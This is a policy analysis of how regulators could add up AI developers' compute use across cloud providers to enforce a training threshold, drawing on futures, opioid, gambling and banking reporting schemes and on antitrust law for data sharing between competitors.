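Without a reporting floor, three providers with 2,000 customers each would send 6,000 records a month, nearly all of them about companies far below the threshold. But the floor has to be low enough to catch a customer that splits its work across providers. With *n* providers and a threshold of *T*, a floor of *T*/*n* guarantees at least one report on any customer that reaches *T*, because if every share were below *T*/*n*, the total would be below *T*.

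With three providers and a threshold of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the floor is 0.833 × 10²⁵. A and B each supplied more than that, so they report Larkfield. C supplied 0.829 × 10²⁵, just under the floor, so it doesn't report. The regulator's total is 2.90 × 10²⁵, which is too low but still over the threshold.

A more even split would hide the customer's tier. If a company used 0.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP at A and 0.82 × 10²⁵ at each of B and C, its total would be 2.54 × 10²⁵, but the regulator would see only A's 0.90 × 10²⁵. A customer that one provider has reported may have *n* − 1 other shares just below the floor. The table shows how much compute can go unreported this way, for chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization.

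| Number of providers | Floor of *T*/*n* (10²⁵ FLOP) | Chips that reach the floor in 90 days | Most that can be missing after one report (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | About 2,700 | Just under 1.67 |
| 10 | 0.25 | About 800 | Just under 2.25 |
| 50 | 0.05 | About 160 | Just under 2.45 |

The regulator has to count every provider a customer could use, and that number changes. A customer using *n* providers can leave almost *n* times the floor unreported by keeping its share at each one just below the floor. This is harmless while the floor is *T*/*n*, because the unreported total is less than *T*. But suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP for ten providers and five more enter the market. A customer that uses 0.24 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of the fifteen uses 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, and no provider reports it.

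Lowering the floor reduces the missing amount but requires many more reports. To keep the missing amount to a tenth of the threshold with ten providers, the floor would have to be about 0.028 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 90 chips for 90 days.

Using registration numbers would be less burdensome. Providers could report all use, however small, by customers with a number, and apply the floor only to customers without one. The regulator would then have complete totals for registered customers and could use reports above the floor to find customers that should have registered but didn't. After one report on an unregistered customer, the regulator could ask the other providers for their shares of its compute use. Those providers would then learn that the customer is under scrutiny, so the regulator should rarely ask.

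The floor should be in chip-hours, which providers can read from their bills. On these chips, 0.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.7 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilization and about 1.2 million at 60 percent. The floor should be the lower figure, which is safer.

### Warnings before the threshold

Egan and Heim propose warnings for each provider, for example at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. These would work better if they were based on the customer's combined total. A regulator adding up Larkfield's compute would get the warnings on days 21 and 33. If each provider counted only its own share, the only warning would go to provider A on day 46, after Larkfield had passed the threshold.

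Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it, because frontier training uses much more compute than other work. Few warnings would then concern borderline cases. That pattern is less likely under a rule that counts all of a customer's use, because a company serving models to a growing number of users may approach the threshold gradually.

A provider can also look at a customer's pace. By day 60, A has supplied two-thirds of the threshold, and another month at the same pace would take Larkfield over it. A can therefore flag Larkfield without knowing anything about B or C.

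The test could run earlier. For example, providers could be required to flag any customer whose compute use over one week, if continued, would pass the threshold within 100 days. A would then flag Larkfield on day 7. With a 90-day limit, A would not flag Larkfield, because it would supply 2.49 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, just short of the threshold. Larkfield's use would take 121 days to reach the threshold at B and 181 days at C, so neither would flag it under either limit.

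This rate test is good at finding customers that keep switching providers. If a company rented 18,000 chips from each provider for 12 days before moving to the next, each would supply 0.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the three-provider floor, but the company would reach the threshold in 41 days. The test would also flag a customer that rented 8,000 chips for one week and then stopped, having used 8 percent of the threshold. The regulator should therefore review a flagged customer's contracts before deciding whether to move the customer to the higher tier.

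The test fails when a customer spreads its work thinly across many providers. A customer with 1,000 chips at each of 18 providers uses as much compute as Larkfield, but its use at any one provider would take about two years to reach the threshold.

### Daily reports on futures traders

US futures regulators have added up large traders' positions across brokers for decades. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something, such as corn, at a set price on a later date. A trader who controls enough of a market can manipulate the price, and traders often hold contracts through several brokers. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) therefore requires brokers and clearing members (the firms that settle trades with the exchange) to report their large customers' positions every day.

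The reporting floor ranges from 25 contracts to more than 1,000, depending on the market. The CFTC can raise or lower it, taking into account the size of the whole market and of traders' usual positions. Once a customer reaches the floor in contracts for any one expiry month, the broker must report everything the customer holds in that commodity. This is similar to removing the floor for registered compute customers, except that it applies separately at each broker. If the floor is 250 contracts, a trader with 240 at each of three brokers has 720 contracts that no broker has to report.

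The CFTC uses information from brokers and traders to work out which accounts belong together. The broker files a form that names the account's owner, the person who controls its trading and any related accounts. The agency can also make the trader file a more detailed form. Staff then decide whether the account belongs to a new trader or to one they already know.

The reported positions usually cover 70 to 90 percent of all open contracts in a market. The rest are in holdings below the floor, and the reports alone can't show whether some of these belong to one large position. The CFTC can order a trader to supply more information about its trading. It doesn't do this often, but considers it useful when a trader trades through many firms and the normal reports may be incomplete. A compute regulator could calculate a similar coverage figure by dividing the chip-hours in providers' reports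 by the chip-hours their data centers could have supplied.

The CFTC's experience also shows that a report format can become outdated. The agency used a format with only 80 characters per record until its *Large Trader Reporting Requirements* (2024) replaced it. Firms got two years to switch, according to CME Group's *Position Reporting Under CFTC Part 17*, and a conditional no-action letter followed in January 2026. AI chips change much faster than futures contracts, so a compute scheme should let the regulator add a chip model or number format without rewriting the rule.

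### The opioid sales database

Another US agency, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), collected reports from individual suppliers for years before it gave them any of the combined information. Makers and distributors of controlled drugs must report their transactions to the agency. DEA's *Automation of Reports and Consolidated Orders System (ARCOS)* describes the database that tracks the drugs from the factory to the pharmacy or hospital. Distributors must also identify suspicious orders, but the agency left each one to do this from its own records, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going*. A distributor could receive a modest order from a pharmacy without knowing that the pharmacy was buying the same amount from five others.

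In February 2018, the DEA gave more than 1,500 drug manufacturers and distributors a tool that showed how many competitors had sold a particular drug to a prospective customer in the last six months (DEA, 2018). Distributors had also wanted to see the amounts sold, according to LexBlog's *DEA gives wholesalers access to some ARCOS data but not quantities purchased* (2018). Congress then passed a law requiring the agency to share anonymized data. The updated tool shows how many distributors sold the drug to the customer and how much each one sold, without naming them (DEA, 2019).

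Suppose a pharmacy has bought 20,000 doses a month from each of six distributors. A seventh distributor looks up the pharmacy and sees that six unnamed suppliers each sold it 120,000 doses over six months. The distributor can add these up to 720,000, ask the pharmacy why it needs another supplier, and use this information to make its own judgment.

Opioid prescribing was already falling in the United States when the tool appeared, so a later drop in suspicious sales would not by itself show that the tool worked. The DEA still uses it. NCPA's *Register for DEA's free ARCOS virtual seminar* (2025) advertised training on a Retail Buyers Lookup Tool, which seems to be the tool's current form.

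The earlier period is more instructive for compute. An opinion article in Drug Topics blames the agency for failing to stop the opioid crisis despite having a comprehensive database. The article overstates the database's coverage, since it does not record sales to patients. But the agency did have records of each pharmacy's purchases from all its suppliers, which no distributor had, and these records were not enough to prevent the crisis. A compute regulator therefore needs a duty to act on a customer's total within a fixed time, and has to tell the providers when their own duties change.

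The DEA's tool also reveals more than a compute provider needs to know. If a customer has only two suppliers, each can recognize the other's sales even without names.

### Germany's deposit limit

Germany checks online gambling deposits centrally before they are completed. A player may normally deposit no more than €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. The treaty between the German states (Gesetze Bayern, *GlüStV 2021*) requires an operator to send the player's identity and the intended amount to a central file before completing a deposit. The operator then learns whether the player has already used up the limit and whether the new deposit would exceed it.

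Suppose a player with a €1,000 limit has deposited a total of €700 with two operators and tries to deposit €400 with a third. The third operator must refuse, and it learns that €300 of the limit remains. If the player had tried to deposit €200, the operator would have learned only that the deposit was allowed. The file records an approved deposit immediately, so the next operator's check includes it.

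The central file, part of a system called LUGAS, matches players without keeping their names. Buchholz (2022) explains in *Zum Erlaubnisverfahren virtuelles Automatenspiel (Teil 1) und zu den Zentraldateien* that an operator sends a player's personal details once, at registration. The system turns them into a pseudonym, deletes the details and links the pseudonym to the player's account number at each operator. A rule sets how names are transliterated, presumably so that two operators don't spell the same name differently. The system deletes deposit records after the end of the month.

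Work on LUGAS began in mid-2020, and the system started operating on June 30, 2021. By March 2022 it had 11 operators and more than 350,000 players, according to Buchholz, a state official involved in licensing. In 2025 it processed data from more than 60 operators and about five million players, according to SBC News' *GGL plans for LUGAS expansion as lead evidence provider of German gambling* (2026). Operators pay for the system through a fee per query. The *Preisliste Zentraldateien LUGAS* (2023) from GGL, the national gambling regulator, sets this fee at 0.389 euro cents, or €3,890 per million queries.

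A compute provider could make a similar query before signing a large contract. It would send the customer's registration number, the number of chips and the dates, and the regulator would add these to the contracts already on file. If A signed with Larkfield first, the forecast would be 1.66 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the lower tier would apply. When B asked, the forecast would rise to 2.90 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator would then have to inform A as well as B, because the new contract changes A's duties too, whereas in the gambling system only the operator that asks has to act, by refusing the deposit. The regulator should also record a proposed contract as soon as a provider asks about it. Otherwise, A and B could ask on the same day and both be told that the lower tier applies.

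Exceptions can weaken a limit even when the regulator adds up the shares correctly. In Germany, players who prove they can afford it may get a limit of up to €10,000. The journalists' group Investigate Europe accused the states of secretly letting operators skip the strict checks on players' finances (SBC News, 2025). Large customers could press compute regulators for similar exemptions from the higher tier.

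Players can also leave the system by using unlicensed sites. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. University of Hohenheim's *Newsletter August 2025* (2025) reported that the regulator found 858 unlicensed German-language sites in 2024 and put their business at 3 to 4 percent of the whole legal gambling market. Critics cited by SBC News say that less than half of online gambling now takes place on licensed sites. The estimates differ partly because the regulator's percentage includes casinos and betting shops in the legal market, while the critics' figure covers only online gambling. LUGAS can't be used to check either estimate, since it has no data from unlicensed sites. A compute regulator would have the same difficulty judging its own success, because its records would come only from providers that comply.

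### Checking whether the reports are complete

A provider might fail to report a customer through carelessness or because the customer asked it not to. The CFTC can check for such gaps independently because exchanges report how many contracts each clearing member has in total. It asks questions if a member's large customers appear to hold more than the member's total, or if that total is many times the reporting floor but the member reports few large customers or none.

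AI compute isn't traded on an exchange, so the best independent evidence is the number of chips a provider has. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a related check for chip exports, in which software would compare companies' filings with export licenses, shipment records and serial numbers, and flag any large customer for whom a filing is missing. For compute, the regulator could start with the number of chips a provider has installed and ask the provider to account for all the hours those chips were available. The table shows this for an invented provider with 50,000 chips over 60 days.

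| Item | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Available: 50,000 chips for 1,440 hours | 72 |
| Customers reported individually | 41 |
| Customers below the floor, as one combined figure | 9 |
| The provider's own use | 10 |
| Idle or under repair | 6 |
| Not accounted for | 6 |

The missing 6 million chip-hours are slightly more than C's entire supply to Larkfield. At 40 percent utilization, they could provide 0.86 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of the threshold.

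The provider might claim that those chips were idle too. An H100 in use draws very roughly 1.3 kilowatts, including its part of the server and cooling, so 6 million chip-hours spread over two months would draw about 5 megawatts. Idle chips draw much less, and the electricity meter should show the difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says power monitoring can already be used as a rough check. It also warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often such monitoring gives false alarms.

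This check works better on small providers than on large ones. For a cloud company with 500,000 chips, a 1 percent error over 60 days is 7.2 million chip-hours, which is more than C supplied to Larkfield. The regulator would notice if a company that size reported only half its business, but it could miss one hidden customer whose usage was smaller than the error.

The number of installed chips is also hard to get. Nvidia sells partly through server makers and distributors, which supply many small resellers, so the first buyer of a chip is often not the company that runs it. BIS export records show what a company has received over time, not what is in its data center today. US export rules don't generally require companies to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note one exception, a BIS program that requires approved data centers to keep such logs and report twice a year. Extending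 that duty to every large provider would give the regulator a capacity figure to check usage reports against. Chips sold within the United States produce no export record, so manufacturers would have to report those sales separately.

### Foreign providers, private data centers and smuggled chips

Complete reports from every domestic provider would still leave out compute abroad. Suppose A is American and B and C are European, and each side adds up only its own providers' reports. The US total for Larkfield is 1.66 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the European total is 2.07 × 10²⁵. Both are under the threshold, so the two regulators have the same problem the providers had. They could solve it by exchanging totals for registered customers. Without such an agreement, the United States could require foreign cloud companies to file reports as a condition of buying US chips, much as Avellar and Grunewald's audits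 would.

The regulator's total also leaves out private data centers. Egan and Heim suggest that a scheme could include companies with enough chips of their own to pass the threshold. Such a company would report on itself, so the regulator would have to check its figures against chip deliveries and electricity bills. Infrared images can reveal the heat from a site its owner hasn't declared, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

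Smuggled chips drop out of the records after the last lawful sale. If a company has bought 10,000 chips and an inspector finds 7,000, the regulator learns that 3,000 are missing but not who is using them. Without an inspection, it may not learn that any are missing. The customers most determined to avoid a threshold are also the most likely to use smuggled chips, so a low official total is weak evidence that a company uses little compute if it has other reasons to hide its use. Avellar and Grunewald add that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute, in which case no threshold would catch them.

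### Staff, money and enforcement

BIS is the obvious body to run such a scheme in the United States, but it is already overstretched. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it had a relatively small budget and outdated technology as of July 2026. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up the shortfall.

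Adding up the shares each month would take few people. Suppose 30 providers each report 20 customers, which makes 600 records a month. If 5 percent of these have doubtful links and each takes a day to resolve, the work would occupy fewer than two full-time employees. A complete unit would also need engineers, auditors, lawyers and security staff. With 20 people at $250,000 each, it would cost $5 million a year, or about 1 percent of the budget request. Providers could cover this with a fee of roughly $700 per record, which is small compared with Larkfield's $52 million in rentals.

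These numbers are guesses, and they leave out the cost of building and protecting the system. A database of every large AI developer's compute would attract spies and competitors. The SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database of US stock trades, has been controversial. Cryptographic methods could reduce the risk by calculating a total without revealing the individual shares.

Costs rise quickly if a scheme covers everyone. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with financial crime rules, which cover ordinary account holders as well as suspicious ones. The Treasury's FinCEN, which enforces those rules, had a 2024 budget of $229 million, with funding for 350 staff. There are far fewer compute providers than banks, and a reporting floor would exempt nearly all of the compute providers' customers.

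A new regulator may find expertise harder to get than money. Providers would understand their own machines much better than the regulator does, and could exploit this when explaining an idle cluster or a low utilization figure. Egan and Heim recommend bringing in outside researchers and paying rewards to employees who report violations. An employee might well know about a hidden customer that is too small to show up in a comparison with installed chips.

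The regulator must also be willing to punish providers that don't report. For more than a decade after US banks first had to report large cash transactions, regulators did not enforce the requirement and few banks complied. In 1985, the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Egan and Heim write that reports from banks then rose sharply and the banks' customers became more evasive. A compute regulator should expect the same and be ready to lower its reporting threshold soon after its first large fine.

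## Sharing usage data between rival providers

Providers could also work out a customer's total by sharing usage data with each other. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform for this, which could resemble the arrangements US banks use against financial crime. A direct exchange needs no new agency or government database. But the providers compete for the same customers, and each would see rivals' figures that it normally has to guess.

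### Asking, answering and using the answer

Only providers that supply a customer, or are about to sign a contract with it, have duties that depend on its total compute, so only they need the right to ask rivals about its usage. They also need a trigger for asking, or they would ask about every customer. The reporting floor described earlier, the threshold divided by the number of providers, can serve as the trigger, because at least one provider will have supplied that much to any customer whose total reaches the threshold. Direct exchange also has an advantage over reports with a floor, because once one provider asks, the others can reply with whatever they supplied, including amounts below the floor.

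Suppose there are ten providers, so the trigger is 0.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield AI's usage at Provider A passes it on day 10. If B and C reply with the compute Larkfield has used so far, the total is only 0.62 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. If they reply with the capacity Larkfield has contracted for, A can forecast the full 3.73 × 10²⁵. The second answer is far more useful, but A also learns from it how many chips its rivals have committed to Larkfield and until when.

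A has to tell B and C the result, since their duties change as well. It also has to ask every provider in the scheme, because it doesn't know which ones Larkfield uses. With 30 providers, 27 that do no business with Larkfield would learn that it is a large customer of A. If each of the 30 asks the other 29 about 20 customers a month, they exchange 17,400 requests a month, compared with 600 records under central aggregation.

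Each provider should use what it learns from the other only to choose a due diligence tier, question the customer or report to the authorities. Its compliance staff need to hear what salespeople know about a customer's other contracts, but they must not tell the sales team anything they learn through the exchange.

### Section 314(b) and US banks

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets US financial institutions share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. The implementing rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, covers institutions that must run an anti-money-laundering program, and associations of those institutions. Before sharing, an institution must file a notice with FinCEN, which lasts one year, and take reasonable steps to check that the other party has filed one too,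 for example by looking at FinCEN's list.

The recipient may use the information to identify and report suspicious activity, to decide whether to open or keep an account or go ahead with a transaction, or to comply with the anti-money-laundering rules, and must keep it secure. In return, a safe harbor protects both sides from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer. An institution that skips the notice, the check or the limits on use loses that protection.

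FinCEN widened its reading of Section 314(b) on June 12, 2026. Institutions may now share information on suspected fraud without identifying any laundered money, and may do so in real time over electronic platforms, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026). They may send a warning even if they have no reason to think the recipient deals with the customer. They may not share suspicious activity reports, the confidential forms they file with FinCEN, although two institutions can prepare one together. The U.S. Department of the Treasury lists IP addresses and accounts with similar identifying details among the data they can exchange. A compute provider would need the same kinds of evidence to link LF Research Inc. to Larkfield.

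The safe harbor may protect banks less than it appears to. In American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*, Daniel Stipano, a former bank regulator now at Davis Polk, says that no court has tested the safe harbor and that the statute covers money laundering rather than fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the guidance.

FinCEN counts how often institutions mention section 314(b) in their suspicious activity reports. The figures below come from its *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024), *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025) and *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

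| Fiscal year | Registered institutions | Institutions that cited 314(b) | Reports that cited it | Share of all suspicious activity reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,790 | 1,300 | Over 26,400 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | Over 6,100 | 1,693 | 48,223 | 1.0% |
| 2025 | Over 7,200 | Over 1,690 | Over 65,480 | 1.4% |

Reports citing the section rose about two and a half times in two years, while the number of institutions citing it hardly changed after 2024. Fewer than a quarter of the institutions registered in 2025 cited it. These counts miss cases in which sharing cleared a customer, because nobody files a report then, and they don't show whether the shared information was decisive in the cases that were reported. They suggest that when sharing is voluntary, many firms sign up but a minority do most of the sharing.

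That would be a serious weakness in a compute scheme. A bank investigating a suspicious customer learns something from each reply, even if other banks don't reply. But a compute scheme adds up the providers' shares, so if even one is missing, such as B's, Larkfield's total can fall below the threshold.

The banks' trigger for sharing doesn't suit compute either. A financial institution shares information because it suspects a crime, but a developer renting chips from three clouds isn't suspicious. A compute exchange would need a trigger based on the size of a customer's usage. It would also need its own law, because cloud companies are not financial institutions and can't use section 314(b).

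### Singapore's COSMIC platform

Singapore has a data-sharing platform closer to what compute providers would need. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC with six large commercial banks on April 1, 2024. Sharing was voluntary at first and covered three risks: misuse of companies and other legal persons, misuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation (MAS (2024)).

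COSMIC has three kinds of message. A bank can send a Request to another bank when a customer's behavior shows enough warning signs. At a higher level of risk, it sends a Provide message, which gives information, without being asked, to other banks linked to the customer's activity. If the bank has also filed a suspicious transaction report and decided to end the relationship, it uses an Alert to put the customer on a watch list. Global Compliance News (2021) described a design in which Provide messages would be compulsory, and the receiving bank would have to assess the customer and send further messages if necessary.

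MAS gives the banks the exact thresholds privately, according to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, presumably so that customers can't stay just below them. Devaraj and Wong (2024) reported in *New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched* that ordinary legitimate transactions should not trigger any sharing and that banks don't tell customers they are on the watch list. A bank also shouldn't drop a customer solely because of information on COSMIC, even a watch-list entry (The Edge Singapore).

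Two levels of sharing, one optional and one compulsory, would work for compute if the compulsory level came early enough. Suppose a provider may ask the others about a customer once its own share of that customer's compute reaches 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and must inform them at 1.25 × 10²⁵. Provider A could ask about Larkfield from day 19, when the three shares add up to 1.18 × 10²⁵, and see that Larkfield would pass the threshold about three weeks later. If A chose not to ask, it would not have to inform B and C until day 46, five days after Larkfield had passed the threshold, and B and C would never have to inform the others.

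COSMIC's results are encouraging but vague. The banks have filed additional suspicious transaction reports and closed "a significant number" of suspicious accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore, which gives no figures. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, recommended in May 2026 that Singapore expand the platform (Singapore Law Watch). The government plans to add other major banks and allow sharing in "significant cases" beyond the three risks (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, 2026). MAS expects this to take up to two years. It is wary of "undue de-risking", where banks drop legitimate customers to avoid risk. The compute equivalent would be a start-up that can't rent chips because someone confused it with another company.

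### The Dutch monitoring company

In 2020, five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and de Volksbank) set up a joint company, Transactie Monitoring Nederland (TMNL). Under section 314(b) and COSMIC, a bank starts with a customer it already has doubts about, whereas TMNL pooled payment records and searched them for patterns that no single bank could see, such as money moving in a circle through accounts at several banks. The banks replaced names with pseudonyms before sending the records. TMNL returned its alerts to the banks concerned, which investigated their own customers and reported to the authorities if necessary.

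TMNL began with business customers. A bill to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis met strong opposition, and in 2022 the Dutch data protection authority warned that it would amount to mass surveillance by banks. In 2024, the EU adopted an anti-money-laundering regulation that allows banks to exchange information mainly about higher-risk customers. Pooling everyone's payments to find out who was high-risk no longer fitted the rules, and the banks scaled the company back that year, three years before the regulation was due to apply.

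A compute exchange could avoid the same outcome by including only customers above a set size from the start, which would limit it to perhaps a few hundred companies. TMNL's structure is also worth copying, because the banks sent their records to a separate company and not to one another. But the banks ended up with less than they had planned because they built the system before they had secure legal authority for it, and compute providers would also be building without that authority.

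### What a rival could do with the data

The figures in an exchange are commercially sensitive even though they contain no prices. Once A knows that B supplied 8.6 million chip-hours and C 5.8 million, it can work out that it has 44 percent of Larkfield's business, B has 33 percent and C has 22 percent. From the contract dates, A can also tell when Larkfield will next be looking for chips.

A could use this to go after B's part of the business with a well-timed offer. This is ordinary competition, and Larkfield might get a lower price. The greater danger to customers is that A learns how little its rivals can offer. If C owns 5,000 chips and rents 4,000 of them to Larkfield, A knows that C has at most 1,000 to spare. If B is also full, Larkfield can't get a large block from anyone else, and A can charge Larkfield more than it charges a customer with alternatives. On A's 11.5 million chip-hours,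 a 10 percent increase on a price of $2 per chip-hour brings in an extra $2.3 million.

Providers might also stop competing for each other's customers without agreeing to. At present, a provider that loses work can't be sure it went to a rival, which protects a rival that quietly offers a discount. With shared monthly figures, the provider would see its loss appear as the rival's gain and could retaliate by undercutting the rival elsewhere. If every provider expects this, each is safest leaving the others' customers alone. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it depends on providers being able to see quickly when one of them undercuts the others.

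Some providers also want the data because they build AI models themselves. A developer that goes from 5,000 chips to 18,000 and runs them steadily for weeks is probably training a large model. A competitor could estimate the size of the training run from the chip-hours and guess the release date from the end of the contract. Google, for example, could then adjust the release of its own model or decide how urgently to supply the developer with more chips.

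*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes the parent companies of the three big clouds as suppliers, customers, competitors and investors of the companies that use those clouds. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) documented this in a January 2025 staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had acquired equity, rights to a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted or to exercise control. OpenAI and Anthropic had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The FTC's staff also found that the partnerships could give a cloud company sensitive technical and business information about its partner that others can't get.

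The report identified risks but didn't accuse any of the companies of misusing what they had learned. It also showed that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated over what each partner could see. A direct exchange would send some of that information to every other provider in the scheme, including those the developer had chosen not to deal with.

### How concentrated the market is

Both American and European law treat information exchanges between rivals more severely when a few firms control the market, since fewer firms can coordinate more easily. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two-thirds of the cloud market and operate about six in ten of the world's AI data centers, according to Ramzanali. The three largest US commercial banks have 35 percent of their market. Thousands of banks exchanging information about suspects would find it hard to divide customers among themselves, but three cloud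 providers would not, which is a reason for caution about copying section 314(b).

The CMA reached similar conclusions when it finished its investigation of the UK cloud market in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of UK customers' spending, while Google had a much smaller share. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched provider in a year, partly because of fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds. Amazon and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. The CMA recommended considering both companies for special regulation under the UK's digital markets law.

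Neither set of figures measures AI chip rental alone, and that market has more entrants. Specialists such as Nscale and Volta have won contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Tacit collusion is also harder because demand changes fast and large contracts are negotiated privately. Ramzanali counts the private discounts among the market's failings because customers can't compare prices, but rivals can't compare them either, which makes it harder to collude. Exchanging usage data would reveal some of this hidden information to providers but not to customers.

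### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. Unless an exchange of information is part of a price-fixing agreement, courts judge it under the rule of reason, weighing its likely harm to competition against its benefits.

In the leading case, *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering particular customers. They argued that they were complying with another law, which let a seller give one customer a discount only to match a rival's offer. The Supreme Court said that exchanges of information can make markets more efficient and aren't automatically illegal, and it told courts to look at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. But it did not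 accept compliance with the other law as an excuse for the calls. A compute provider that says it asked a rival about Larkfield in order to choose the right tier would be making a similar argument, and could expect a similar ruling unless the law required it to ask.

In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court found it illegal for makers of cardboard boxes to give each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a named customer. The eighteen firms involved had about 90 percent of the trade in the southeastern United States. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), which concerned oil companies sharing salary data, a federal appeals court considered how recent and specific the data were and whether they were public. Larkfield's usage data would be current, specific to one customer and confidential, all of which would count against an exchange. The data would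 show quantities rather than prices, which would help the providers, though perhaps not by much when the quantities reveal who has spare chips.

US agencies used to offer more certainty. Under a safety zone they wrote for health care in the 1990s, which lawyers also applied to other industries, the agencies would normally not challenge an exchange if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five firms contributed to each figure, and no firm accounted for more than 25 percent of any figure. The Justice Department withdrew that guidance in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them.

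Larkfield's figures would have failed the old test anyway, because there were only three contributors and A's share was 44 percent. Even a customer with five equal suppliers would have had to wait three months for its total, and a 60-day training run would be over by then. Providers today have to rely on court decisions or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The letter doesn't stop private parties from suing for triple damages.

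### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordination between companies that restrict competition by object or by effect. An exchange of information restricts competition by object if it is harmful enough by nature, and the competition authority then doesn't have to prove any actual effect on the market. For other exchanges, the authority has to examine the actual or likely effects. UK law draws the same distinction.

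The Court of Justice applied the first category to a pure exchange of information in *Banco BPN/BIC Português* (2024). Banks in Portugal had swapped planned loan terms and monthly lending volumes for more than ten years. The court held that exchanging confidential information about future intentions can restrict competition by object, even without a wider cartel. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors list current and future production capacity among the information that can put an exchange in this category. Data on contracted chips comes close to that description. Sharing past usage is safer, although *John Deere v Commission* (1998) shows that it can still be illegal by effect. Tractor makers in the United Kingdom had exchanged detailed sales figures, but not prices, and the court upheld the Commission's objection because the figures let a few large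 firms follow each other's sales closely.

A more favorable precedent is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), in which the court considered a Spanish register that showed lenders how much a borrower already owed elsewhere. Without such a register, a lender can't see a borrower's other debts, much as a cloud provider can't see a customer's compute use at other providers. The court said that such a register doesn't, in principle, have the effect of restricting competition if the market isn't highly concentrated, lenders can't identify one another from the data, and every lender can join on equal terms.

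A compute register could easily meet the third condition, but the CMA's figures make it doubtful that it could meet the first. Whether it meets the second depends on its design. Hundreds of banks might have lent to a borrower in Spain, but only a handful of firms can supply 6,000 advanced chips, so removing the providers' names would often do little to conceal their identities.

### Four designs against the tests

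Exchanging raw figures is the riskiest design because it combines recent data, named customers and a concentrated market, much as in the cardboard box case. The providers could point to a real public benefit, but under either legal system they would have to explain why achieving it required seeing each other's shares. A provider needs to know only the customer's tier, which it can learn without seeing any other provider's chip-hours.

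Delaying the data makes the exchange safer but the total less useful. A proposed settlement from November 2025 suggests how long a delay the Justice Department now wants. It would let RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least a year old. Compute figures that old could support an investigation of past evasion, but a provider couldn't use them to decide which checks to make today.

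Reporting usage in bands is more promising for a small group of providers. Suppose each provider reports a customer's use in steps of 0.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Larkfield's shares become 1.5–2.0 at A, 1.0–1.5 at B and 0.5–1.0 at C, so its total is between 3.0 and 4.5 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold even at the low end. But the uncertainty grows with each provider. With ten, the range is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP wide, twice the threshold, so the bands would have to be much narrower to be useful, and narrow bands reveal nearly as much as raw data. Even with wide bands, A would learn that B is a substantial supplier to Larkfield.

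An independent intermediary can receive exact figures, add them up and send back only the tier. A would learn that Larkfield is over the threshold, but not how the rest of its compute divides between B and C. The Commission's guidelines favor this kind of arrangement, and it removes most of what worried the courts in the tractor and cardboard cases. But using an intermediary isn't enough by itself. The Justice Department sued Agri Stats in 2023 over reports that the company compiled for meat processors, alleging that the processors could use them to restrict supply and raise prices. The content of the intermediary's replies matters more than its independence. Like a regulator, it should reply only on fixed dates. It should not sell market reports on the side, and its staff should not return to sales jobs at the providers soon afterward.

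The intermediary's main weakness is that it can't compel anyone to take part. Providers with something to hide, or with a valuable customer who objects, could stay out. Those that took part would carry the legal risk themselves, because the arrangement would still be an agreement between competitors.

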